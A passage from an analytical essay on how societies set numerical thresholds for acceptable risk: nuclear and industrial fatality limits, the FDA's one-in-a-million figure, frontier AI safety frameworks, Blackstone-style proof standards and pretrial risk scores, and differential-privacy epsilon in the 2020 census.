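ONR may let a plant run above one of these ceilings if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that, apart from legal limits on radiation doses, the figures are policy for inspectors and not law. It calls the lower line an "objective". The 2026 draft renames it the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to treat it as a target. ONR therefore uses one in a million as the level below which inspectors should spend their time elsewhere, which does not imply that an operator is entitled to impose such a risk.

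### Risks that people already run

HSE based its ceiling on workers' risk of death on accident statistics. Coal-face workers, roofers and offshore oil workers faced a yearly risk of around 1 in 1,000, which HSE judged to be the most that substantial groups of workers ordinarily accept. Fishermen, divers and helicopter pilots faced higher risks, but HSE treated them as exceptions. It set the ceiling for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000. HSE gave no calculation for this reduction, saying only that the need for at least a factor of ten "seems clear" and noting that the resulting limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

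The choice of group largely determines the result. The same document puts the average yearly risk at roughly 1 in 4,000 in metal manufacturing and 1 in 20,000 across all manufacturing. Applied to the average for all manufacturing, the same method would give ceilings of 1 in 20,000 for workers and 1 in 200,000 for the public.

Even if HSE did pick the right group, its statistics would show only what risk those workers bear, not that anyone may impose the same risk on others. A roofer is paid for the danger and can, at least in principle, find other work, whereas someone who lives beside a plant hasn't agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from it. HSE partly concedes this when it observes that people want risks added by others to be very low compared with the ones they choose. This supports a stricter limit for the public, but doesn't settle whether it should be three, ten or a hundred times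 stricter.

The fact that people already face a natural risk does not justify imposing an equal risk on them. According to HSE, a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance of dying within a year, and a man of 40 had a 1 in 600 chance. If existing risks justified adding as much again, a factory could expose the older man to about nine times as much danger as the younger one. Lightning gives each of us a yearly risk of about 1 in 10 million, and nobody infers that a company may kill people at the same rate. When a comparison with existing risks is persuasive, it is because the people who took those risks knew about them, had other options and got something in return. Those conditions justify the risk, so an analyst has to check whether they hold for the people who would bear the new one.

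The comparison does show how little a small risk changes a person's prospects. An extra risk of 1 in a million raises the 40-year-old's chance of dying this year from about 1,667 in a million to about 1,668. A regulator with few inspectors has good reason to address larger risks first.

### Where "one in a million" came from

In the United States, the figure of 1 in a million for cancer risk began as a way to define "no residue" in food. In 1962 Congress allowed farmers to give food animals drugs that can cause cancer, such as the growth hormone DES, provided that inspectors found "no residue" in the food. *The origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk* describes what followed, drawing partly on the memoir of Joseph Rodricks, who was a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at the time. Chemists developed methods that could find traces earlier tests had missed,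 so the FDA had to decide how sensitive a test must be to establish that there was "no residue". According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, the FDA eventually required tests to detect any residue that would give people a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million on very cautious assumptions, and it counted any smaller residue as none.

The FDA's 1973 proposal used a risk limit of 1 in 100 million, a figure the statistician Nathan Mantel had suggested for purposes of discussion. Mantel later said he and his colleague had pulled it out of a hat. The final rule of 1977 raised the limit a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* quotes the agency's reason, that such a risk is "of insignificant public health concern". For scale, the FDA mentioned that the average American's risk of dying in a car accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year.

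That compares a yearly risk with a lifetime one. Over 70 years, 1 in 4,000 a year adds up to roughly 1 in 57, so the risk from cars was about 17,500 times the FDA's figure, not 250 times. The correction strengthens the FDA's case that the risk is small, but it doesn't justify choosing 1 in 1 million over 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million, which are also tiny beside the risk from cars.

The British and American limits have the same name but differ in strictness. *Concept of De Minimis Risk* defines the American figure as a one-in-a-million added risk over a 70-year lifetime. The British figure is per year, which comes to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years. Course material from the Open University says a one-in-a-million estimate is an upper bound, so the true risk is probably much lower and may be zero, whereas ONR asks for best estimates. The American limit may therefore be well over seventy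 times as strict as the British one.

### Following precedent

By 1991, a risk of one in a million was a common standard of "acceptable" risk for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. For *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, Kelly (1991) telephoned leading federal officials who used the standard, and none could document where it came from. The FDA had published its reasons for the figure in 1977, but others had adopted the figure without those reasons.

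An argument from precedent reuses an earlier limit, on the assumption that the limit was right and that the new case resembles the old one. When regulators copy each other, their agreement is weak evidence that the limit was right. ONR's 2026 draft takes its framework from HSE's 2001 guidance, which took the ceilings from the 1988 document, so all three publications rely on one judgment.

Precedents also conflict, with limits that differ by up to a factor of 1,000. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 for the Canadian Dam Association, 1 in 10,000 for large British plants, and, in the Netherlands, 1 in 100,000 for existing facilities and 1 in a million for new ones. The Dutch limits are especially hard to reconcile with a theory of rights, because a resident's claim not to be killed can't be ten times weaker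 when the factory is old. Old factories are harder to improve, but that difficulty is a matter of cost and doesn't weaken the resident's claim.

The British limit on large accidents takes its figure from an earlier case but applies it to different circumstances. HSE studied the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames and, after improvements, put the yearly chance of an accident there with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000. Ministers judged this risk just tolerable. The 1988 document used Canvey as a guide to risks that society has "little choice but to accept", and said people might reasonably demand less risk where they do have a choice. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 guidance, then proposed 1 in 5,000 as the yearly limit for accidents that kill 50 or more, particularly where there is some choice. The new limit is stricter in one way, since it covers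 much smaller accidents, but a ruling on one existing site can't settle what risk a new site may impose.

Precedent is a better reason to keep limits consistent. If a regulator holds one company to a risk of 1 in 10,000, it needs a reason to allow a competitor a risk of 1 in 9,000.

### What further safety costs

British operators must adopt a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. To apply this test numerically, an analyst needs the precaution's cost, the number of deaths it would prevent, a value for preventing a death, and the factor by which the cost must exceed the benefit to be grossly disproportionate. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure taken from the appraisal of new roads. For high risks, the Office for Nuclear Regulation starts from a factor of 10, which it takes from evidence to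 the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor.

Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 residents to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and a filter would halve it. The filter would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, worth £50,000, or £500,000 with the factor of 10. The operator must install it if it costs £400,000 a year, but not if it costs £600,000. The rule therefore limits how much the operator must spend on safety, and the residents' remaining risk depends on the cost of the filter. HSE accepts that criteria of this type put no upper bound on risk.

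Regulators can base a ceiling on costs by asking what industry can achieve. HSE adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations partly because it was "broadly achievable and measurable". For some dangerous chemicals, it set the maximum exposure at the level practicable in the workplace where exposure is hardest to control. This method assumes that the work done there should continue. If exposure there could be reduced only to a dangerous level, the method would permit that level everywhere.

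In 1980, the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on workplace exposure to benzene. According to *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, the regulator had tried to cut exposure as far as technology allowed without showing that existing levels posed a significant risk. A limit based only on feasibility can be too lax, or strict without protecting anyone, because feasibility doesn't measure harm.

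### What people say or show they accept

HSE defends its lower line partly by how people behave. A yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, about the same as that of electrocution at home, "does not worry us". But the fact that people don't worry about a risk doesn't show that they accept it, because they may not know about it or may have no way to avoid it. By HSE's own figures, the average yearly risk of death from gas in the late 1990s was 1 in 1,510,000, which is below the line. Yet some landlords skipped safety checks and left their tenants in much greater danger, which the tenants did not consent to by continuing to use their boilers.

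People's stated views can also conflict with estimates of risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the public supported a licensing system for adventure centres, although HSE's parent commission had pointed out that the historic risk of death was low. People were concerned about the standard of care that such centres owe to young people, which a probability of death doesn't measure.

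Even in a well-run survey, a majority that accepted a 1 in 10,000 risk in return for cheap electricity would be accepting a risk that falls mostly on the people who live near the plant. A right gives those people little protection if the majority can waive it on their behalf.

### Sixty deaths a year

Suppose an activity exposes each of 60 million people to a 1 in a million risk of death each year. Everyone's risk is at HSE's lower line, where HSE would normally ask for nothing more, but the expected number of deaths is 60 a year. If the deaths are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 10²⁶.

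A right to life could limit either each person's 1 in a million annual risk of death or the 60 deaths expected each year. One argument for limiting individual risk is that rights belong to individuals, so whether an activity violates a person's right shouldn't depend on how many other people live in the country. In a town of 60,000, the same activity would kill one person about every 17 years, and each resident would have the same complaint as each of the 60 million. A limit of 60 total deaths would also allow a government to concentrate the danger, for example by giving 600 people a 1 in 10 chance of death.

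But the 60 who die had as strong a claim to life as anyone the government could have named in advance. A limit on individual risk also lets total deaths grow with the population. At HSE's ceiling of 1 in 10,000, an activity that exposed all 60 million people would kill 6,000 a year, more than the about 5,000 who died annually on British roads when HSE was writing.

Individual risk and expected deaths don't show whether people die separately or together. In a population of 60 million, an activity might kill 60 people separately each year, or have a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 6,000, or a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone. Both measures are the same in all three cases. HSE's limit on large accidents (50 or more deaths, at most once in 5,000 years) doesn't apply to the separate deaths. It rules out the accident that kills 6,000, which is fifty times too frequent, but read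 literally, it permits the 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. HSE meant regulators to extend the limit to larger accidents. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the deaths, the limit for 60 million deaths is about 1 in 6 billion a year.

A limit on individual risk, applied to the people most exposed, best fits a right to life because it is the only kind that stops a policy from concentrating the danger on a few people. Total deaths and very large accidents also matter, but they need separate limits, each with its own justification.

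The choice affects the city with four epidemic policies. Suppose a score of 1 on its life scale means 1,000 deaths a year among a million residents, with other scores in proportion. Testing with manual contact tracing scores 0.10, which is below the ceiling of 0.15 and means 100 deaths a year. If the risk is spread evenly, each resident faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death that year, which is HSE's ceiling for the public. But if all the deaths occur among 10,000 patients whose operations the hospitals postpone, each patient's risk is 1 in 100, and the policy still scores 0.10.

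### Limits for advanced AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published limits on catastrophic harm, and most of these are levels of capability. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company is supposed to add safeguards or stop. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects such limits, including one from the AI company Magic that covers, among other things, a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws.

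In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues contrast this with American aviation, where failures that prevent a safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. A capability level shows that a harm is possible but leaves out much of what makes it likely, such as how many people would attempt it.

Companies have a reason for the substitution, since they can test what a model can do before release but have little or no accident record from which to estimate rare disasters. ONR also doesn't apply its numerical framework to sabotage or theft, because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately and numerical estimates don't suit such threats. Much of the danger from AI comes from people who would misuse it on purpose, so the comparison with the nuclear industry reflects less badly on AI companies than it first appears.

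A limit still has to specify how much risk is too much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies and found none that stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, or that documented a process for setting it. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. ONR's draft also uses 100 deaths, but it adds a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. Without a frequency, xAI's number only defines which disasters count, and nobody outside the company can tell whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a disaster would be too high.

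Many developers instead measure how much risk a model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This repeats the argument from existing risks, but here the developers themselves raise the existing risk. If a rule lets each release add 10 percent to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply that risk by about 2.6 without any of them breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic's framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without them.

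Recent proposals try to restore estimates of probability. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which link the causes of a harm and attach a probability to each link, so that analysts can update the total as evidence comes in. They use phishing as an example but don't propose a definitive threshold. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related method in which analysts split an attack into steps, estimate how often each step succeeds without AI, and use test results to judge how much a model helps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin, for instance in case tests have missed some of a model's abilities. Developers can express a risk as a range of probabilities and damages, but they can also use a single word such as "moderate", so they can follow the code without estimating anyone's chance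 of death.

With better estimates, a developer would know how large the risk is, but someone would still have to choose the ceiling. Borrowing a ceiling from another industry would be a mistake if it were judged only by the risk to each individual, because a small individual risk can mean many deaths in a large population. Across 8 billion people, Britain's lower line of 1 in a million a year would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year, and its ceiling for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would mean 800,000.

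## How limits on restricting liberty are set

Courts sometimes imprison innocent people because judges and juries can rarely be certain of guilt. The law limits this harm by requiring a minimum probability. A court may convict only if it is sure enough that the defendant is guilty, and in much of the United States a judge may jail someone before trial only if that person seems dangerous enough. British safety regulators took their ceilings from accident statistics and earlier rules, but a minimum probability can be calculated with a formula.

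### Deriving a cut-off from the cost of errors

Suppose a court believes that a defendant is guilty with probability p. Let F be the cost of wrongly depriving someone of liberty and M the cost of wrongly releasing someone. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because F arises only if the defendant is innocent. Acquitting has an expected cost of p × M. Convicting is at least as good when p × M ≥ (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

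p ≥ t, where t = F / (F + M).

The same rule applies to detaining someone to prevent a possible future crime, where p is the probability of that crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this use of decision theory to papers by Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969).

The usual source for the relative harm of the two errors is the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold t is 10/11, or 0.91. A ratio of five to one gives 0.83, and twenty to one gives 0.95. Because t depends only on this ratio, neither harm has to be measured in absolute terms.

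F and M should each measure how much worse an error is than the correct verdict for the same defendant, not just how bad the error is. F is the difference in value between acquitting and convicting an innocent person, and M is the difference between convicting and acquitting a guilty one. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) gives an example from the legal scholar Lillquist, who scores a correct acquittal at 0, a correct conviction at 1, a wrongful acquittal at −1 and a wrongful conviction at −10. A wrongful conviction is still ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but F is 10 and M is 2, so t falls to 0.83. Other proposals that keep the ten-to-one ratio between the errors give values of t from 0.55 to 0.95, depending on how they value correct verdicts.

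### Where the ratio comes from

The formula derives the cut-off from a ratio, but the ratio also has to be justified. Defending a cut-off of 0.91 rather than 0.90 requires explaining why a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal rather than nine times. Voltaire would acquit two guilty people to spare one innocent person, which gives a cut-off of 0.67. Benjamin Franklin, in a 1785 letter cited by Teichman (2018), put the number at a hundred, which gives 0.99.

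American judges freely quote such ratios. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, collected them from the case law of all fifty states and the federal courts. They point out that the same courts refuse to define "reasonable doubt", and propose that judges tell jurors the percentage a ratio implies. But a judge who quotes Blackstone is following precedent, so the repetition is no better evidence that ten is the right number than it was for "one in a million".

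The formula is still useful as a test of consistency. A judge who accepts ten to one can't also defend convicting at 0.70, which would imply a ratio of only 2.3 to one. The formula also implies that the cut-off should be lower for lighter penalties, because a wrongful fine does less harm than a wrongful prison term. Teichman describes something similar in existing law, where some offences are designed to require less proof, in effect, and carry smaller punishments.

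### What judges and jurors take "reasonable doubt" to mean

In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) asked judges and jurors to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a similar survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, and reviews the earlier surveys. The last column of the table gives the ratio F/M that would produce each answer.

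| Respondents | Answer | Implied ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 400 state and federal judges (published 1971) | 0.89 on average | 8 |
| 69 jurors (1971) | 0.79 on average | 4 |
| 88 students (1971) | 0.89 on average | 8 |
| 10 judges of one federal court (1978) | from 0.76 to 0.95 | 3 to 19 |
| 195 federal judges (1982) | 0.90 on average | 9 |
| 480 adults eligible for jury service (1996) | 0.61 | 1.6 |
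| 124 judges (2016) | 0.90 on average, standard deviation 0.07 | 9 |

The judges' averages are close to Blackstone's 0.91 and have barely changed in forty years, but the variation between judges is more troubling. Ten judges in a single courthouse gave answers that imply ratios from 3 to 19, so a verdict could depend on which of them heard the case. About a third of Simon and Mahan's judges answered 100 percent, which no finite ratio can produce and which would make almost any conviction impossible. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, also cite research in which a single person's reading of the phrase could range from about 0.50 to over 0.90.

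These surveys are evidence of what people think the phrase means, but they don't show that 0.90 is right. Judges may simply have learned the figure along with Blackstone's maxim. One court has relied on the surveys. In 2004 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals overturned a finding that a juvenile had committed a robbery, because the only witness had put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority cited Simon and Mahan's survey of judges, few of whom would have accepted 80 percent. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". A simpler reason for caution is that confident witnesses can be wrong, so a witness's confidence isn't the probability of guilt.

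One practical advantage of numbers over words is that they can have more effect on decisions. In a 1985 experiment, changing the legal definition of the standard of proof made no difference to mock jurors' verdicts, but jurors acquitted more often when the experimenters stated the standard as a percentage and raised it from 51 to 71 to 91.

### Ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction

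Many people instead read Blackstone as saying that a court's mistakes should include ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that a cut-off of 0.91 doesn't guarantee this ratio.

Suppose there is strong evidence against 80 percent of guilty defendants and 2 percent of innocent ones, and only weak evidence against the rest. Three courts each try 1,000 people and use the same cut-off of 0.91, but the share of defendants who are guilty differs from court to court.

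| Guilty defendants | Probability of guilt, given strong evidence | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 0.997 | 180 | 2 | 90 to 1 |
| 500 | 0.976 | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 300 | 0.945 | 60 | 14 | 4.3 to 1 |

All three courts convict on strong evidence and acquit on weak evidence, which makes guilt at most 65 percent likely. Only the second court produces Blackstone's ratio, and only by chance. That court would produce the same ratio with a cut-off of 50 or 95 percent, because no defendant's probability of guilt lies between those values. Neither the cut-off nor the ratio of errors therefore determines the other. A court that aimed for ten to one would also need to know how many of its defendants were guilty, which the trials are meant to establish.

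### From past crimes to predicted ones

Blackstone's ratio needs rethinking if judges may detain people to prevent crimes, because a wrongful release can then lead to a new victim. Jellema considers an imaginary law that sends repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. Jellema first treats a wrongful release as ten times as bad as a wrongful detention, the reverse of Blackstone's ratio, and gets a cut-off of about 10 percent. Jellema finds this far too low, and so treats a wrongful detention as 0.7 times as bad as a wrongful release. Counting a correct detention as half as bad as a wrongful one then gives a cut-off of 52 percent.

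Jellema calls this method reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they agree. Jellema changed the weights given to the two harms because the first answer looked wrong, so the agreement is weak evidence for 52 percent. A separate argument about the weights supports that figure better. The ratio that Jellema reversed came from an author comparing three days' confinement with a killing, whereas this law allows two years' confinement and most violence isn't murder.

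Asking people doesn't settle the ratio either. In one survey about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals, the median former patient thought one needless use was as bad as 141 failures to use restraints when needed. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses. Under the formula, these answers give cut-offs of 0.99 and 0.125.

Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to compare being jailed with being the victim of a crime, rather than asking them about policy. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People who had been jailed or been victims of crime gave similar answers, so the result probably doesn't come from ignorance of either experience.

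The cut-off is much higher if the harm of detention counts even when the prediction is correct. It counts because a person awaiting trial hasn't been found guilty and doesn't deserve the loss. If detention harms the detainee by D and the crime would harm the victim by H, detention prevents at least as much harm as it causes only when the probability of the crime is at least D/H. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, this cut-off is 1, and a judge could jail someone for a month to prevent an assault only if the assault were certain. Supporters of detention could object that an arrested person's welfare should count for less than a victim's, but Stevenson and Mayson reply that this conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

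### Pretrial risk scores

Many American courts estimate the danger a defendant poses with the Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases. It uses age and criminal history to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of committing a new crime. It also flags defendants with a raised risk of violence.

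A separate grid ties the scores to decisions. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, it sorts each pair of scores into one of six bands. The lowest band is release without supervision. The highest is "detain" if the constitution allows it, and otherwise release under the closest supervision. Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues (2021), in *The Public Safety Assessment, Preventive Detention, and Rebuttable Presumptions in Bernalillo County*, found that 5,550 of 23,345 felony cases, or 23.8 percent, fell into the highest band.

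Local officials decide how to divide the statistical scores into bands. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework* gives the task to a local policy team, and the US Bureau of Justice Assistance says the grid should be a "stakeholder consensus product". As a result, two people with identical scores can face different conditions in different places. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, describes choosing detention thresholds as a policy decision that only looks technical. A 2018 California law would have given the choice to a panel, but voters repealed it in 2020.

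The most recent evaluation, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), covers 10,872 felony cases in two other New Mexico districts. New arrests or charges before the case ended rose from 8 percent at a score of 1 to about 40 percent at a score of 6. The results below show what is at stake in moving the line by applying these rates to three possible positions.

| Who would be detained | People detained | With a new arrest or charge if released | Without one |
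| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 6 | 772 | 312 | 460 |
| Score of 5 or 6 | 1,639 | 607 | 1,032 |
| Score of 4, 5 or 6 | 3,579 | 1,152 | 2,427 |

Lowering the line from 6 to 5 would prevent 295 people from being arrested or charged again and needlessly jail another 572. This is worthwhile under the formula only if a wrongful release is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful detention. For lowering it again to 4 to be worthwhile, a wrongful release would have to be at least about 2.6 times as bad.

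Those ratios may be less acceptable than they look, because "new arrest or charge" includes minor offences. Violence is rarer and harder to predict. Of the people with the violence flag, 12.7 percent had a new violent arrest or charge, against 4.7 percent of the others. *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness* (Moore, Ferguson and Guerin, 2023) examined more than 15,000 felony defendants whom Bernalillo County had released. Among those with both the highest risk score and the violence flag, 7 percent faced a new violent felony charge and 71 percent faced no new charge. Detaining this group to prevent violent felonies makes sense only if a wrongful release is at least 13 times as bad as a wrongful detention, which more than reverses Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. The assessment's designers don't recommend using it to detain people, although some jurisdictions do.

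Moore and colleagues also tested proposals to presume whole classes of defendants dangerous unless the defence proves otherwise. The broadest, such as detaining everyone charged with a violent felony, did little better than picking released defendants at random, and would have jailed 20 or more people to prevent one violent felony. Such a rule would also change who is jailed, because the charge does not affect the two scores behind the county's grid. Ferguson and colleagues found that 57.9 percent of the cases in the lowest band included a violent charge.

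All of these figures describe people who were released, so they can't show how the people judges kept in jail would have behaved. They also count arrests and charges, which miss undetected crimes and include some people who did nothing. And they estimate the effect of a limit that nobody has yet applied. Studies that compare crime and jail numbers before and after a court adopts risk scores have had mixed results, partly because crime rates change for many other reasons.

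A spokesperson for New Mexico's governor responded to the research with a count instead of a rate, citing nearly 100 defendants charged with new violent felonies while on release. Those victims matter, but a count of victims alone would justify detaining everyone, so it has to be compared with the number of people a policy would jail to prevent those crimes.

The law sets no figure for how dangerous a defendant must be to be detained. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed detention on "clear and convincing evidence" that no condition of release would reasonably assure public safety. The 124 judges in the 2016 survey put "clear and convincing" at 73 percent on average, but that is how sure a judge must be that someone is dangerous. A judge could be 90 percent sure that a defendant has a 7 percent chance of committing a violent felony. The Appeal's *Virtually no one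 is dangerous enough to justify jail* calls for laws that state the required probability of harm, the kind of harm, and the period covered.

### Detaining people for what they might do

Some people would reject any such figure because they think the state may never jail a responsible adult solely to prevent a future crime. They argue that people can still decide not to commit a crime, and that jailing them for a prediction treats the decision as already made. The formula can't represent this objection. However large F is, t stays below 1 as long as a wrongful release does some harm, so a sufficiently confident prediction would always justify detention. The objection treats the ban on such detention as a side constraint in Nozick's sense. In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) raises a related objection to American bail reform, arguing that its focus on danger has displaced the constitutional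 right to pretrial liberty and made detention the default.

People who defend confining someone because of a risk usually point to quarantine. Health authorities quarantine travellers and the contacts of infected people, who have done nothing wrong and many of whom turn out to be healthy. If confining someone because of a risk were always wrong, quarantine would be wrong too.

Defenders of the objection can answer that a virus spreads without anyone deciding to spread it, so quarantine doesn't presume that a person will choose to do wrong. But this only partly separates the two cases, because many infected people would stay at home if asked, and the authorities confine them without waiting to find out whether they would.

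Quarantine is a good counterexample to the claim that the state may never confine people for the risk they pose, but it is a poor model for American jails. Quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, carries little blame and ends when the risk does. By contrast, Moore and colleagues note that even a few days in jail can affect a person's job, housing and health. The comparison supports, at most, detention that is as short and mild as the risk allows.

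## How limits on disclosing and withholding information are set

Health authorities must identify an infected person's contacts before quarantining them. The infected person has a claim to confidentiality, and the contacts have a claim to be told that they are at risk. Control over information about oneself and access to information one needs are separate rights, and they can conflict. For example, a woman who learns that she caught a virus at dinner on Tuesday may be able to work out who infected her.

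A limit that protects control over information has to set how much an organisation may reveal about a person, and statisticians have an exact mathematical parameter for this. A limit that protects access to information has to set how serious a risk must be before someone has to disclose it. The UK's highest court considered using percentages to define this duty and rejected them.

### What epsilon means

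Suppose the city publishes the number of infected residents on every street. Anyone who knows the test results of all but one resident of a street can work out the last result by subtraction. To prevent this, the city could add a small random number to each count. Differential privacy measures how much protection these random numbers give.

Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that turns a database into published figures. In the definition that Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) use in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

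Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) is also called the privacy-loss budget, and a smaller value gives more protection. At ε = 0, no single record can affect the output. Changing one record at a time can turn any database into any other, so the output then can't depend on the data at all. A city that wants to publish useful figures can't choose zero.

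The bound is easier to judge as a limit on how much the output can change an observer's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the output equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities above, and that ratio is at most e^ε. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a resident is infected starts with odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, the output can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 99, or a probability of about 2.7 percent.

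| ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | Highest belief, starting from 1 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 percent |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 percent |
| 3 | 20 | 17 percent |
| 5 | 148 | 60 percent |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6 percent |
| 17.14 | about 28 million | over 99.999 percent |

The same increase in epsilon can reduce protection by different amounts, depending on the starting value. Raising epsilon from 0 to 1 adds less than two percentage points to how confident this observer could become, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 43.

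The table gives the worst case, and real observers will often learn much less. The bound covers only what they learn from the person's own record. If the figures show that nearly everyone on a street is infected, an observer may reasonably conclude that a particular resident is too, and would have concluded the same even if that resident had never taken a test.

Epsilon also does not measure the harm of collecting the data. Under policy C, compulsory phone tracing, the city holds a record of everyone's contacts whatever it publishes. Publishing its statistics with ε = 1 would lower C's information score from 0.45 to the ceiling of 0.40 only if enough of the harm in that score came from publication.

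### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the answers people gave in 2020. Its early test files had a privacy-loss budget (epsilon) of 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for data on housing. The bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) describes over 600 experimental runs, after which a committee of senior officials raised the values to 10.3 and 1.9. In June 2021 the committee settled on 17.14 and 2.47 for the data that states use to redraw electoral districts. Budgets for separate releases add up, so the total was 19.61.

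The Bureau based these numbers on the accuracy it needed. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, the target was for the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people to be within 5 percentage points of the share the census counted, at least 95 percent of the time. The April values met the target, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) lists complaints from people who used the test data, including poor accuracy for tribal areas, small towns, race and ethnicity, and vacant homes. The committee changed the algorithm and raised the total from 12.2 to 19.61. This increase of about 60 percent in the total multiplies the largest permitted factor by about 1,650.

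This resembles how the Health and Safety Executive asked what industry could achieve before setting a limit. The accuracy target explains why epsilon couldn't be very small, but not why residents should bear the resulting loss of privacy, and a target of 3 or 10 percentage points would have led to a different epsilon. The committee refused some requests, such as nearly perfect data for individual city blocks, because granting them would have made the protection useless. So it thought privacy had to take priority at some point, but it didn't specify that point numerically.

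It is hard to tell how much protection the final values give. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) calls the protection at such high values "harder to know". The Bureau uses a variant of differential privacy with a second parameter, δ, which allows rare outputs to break the bound. It also publishes some figures exactly, such as each state's population, and by policy does not count them toward the budget.

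The Census Bureau's privacy guarantee for 2020 was weak, but it was better than the 2010 protection because outsiders could examine it. In 2010 the Bureau protected people mainly by swapping records, and it kept the details of the method secret. It has since concluded that modern computers can defeat that method. For 2020 it announced its parameters and promised to release the code.

### What counts as a small epsilon

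Pilgram and colleagues report that companies and governments have used values from 0.1 to more than 18. At the bottom of that range, the observer who starts out 1 percent confident can become 1.1 percent confident. At the top, the bound allows the same observer to become practically certain. Two companies can therefore both truthfully advertise differential privacy while promising very different levels of protection.

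Academics don't agree on acceptable values of epsilon either. Of the papers that Pilgram and colleagues cite, one calls values below 3 low, another calls 4 reasonable, and a third accepts anything below 10. Their panel of thirteen privacy experts endorsed a much stricter position, that epsilon isn't an adequate measure of how exposed people are unless it is close to 0. For higher values, the panel wants analysts to attack the data themselves to see what they can learn. Two members were unsure, and the main worry was that "close to 0" was too strict and should be "small". That change would do very little to resolve the disagreement, because researchers call such a wide range of values small.

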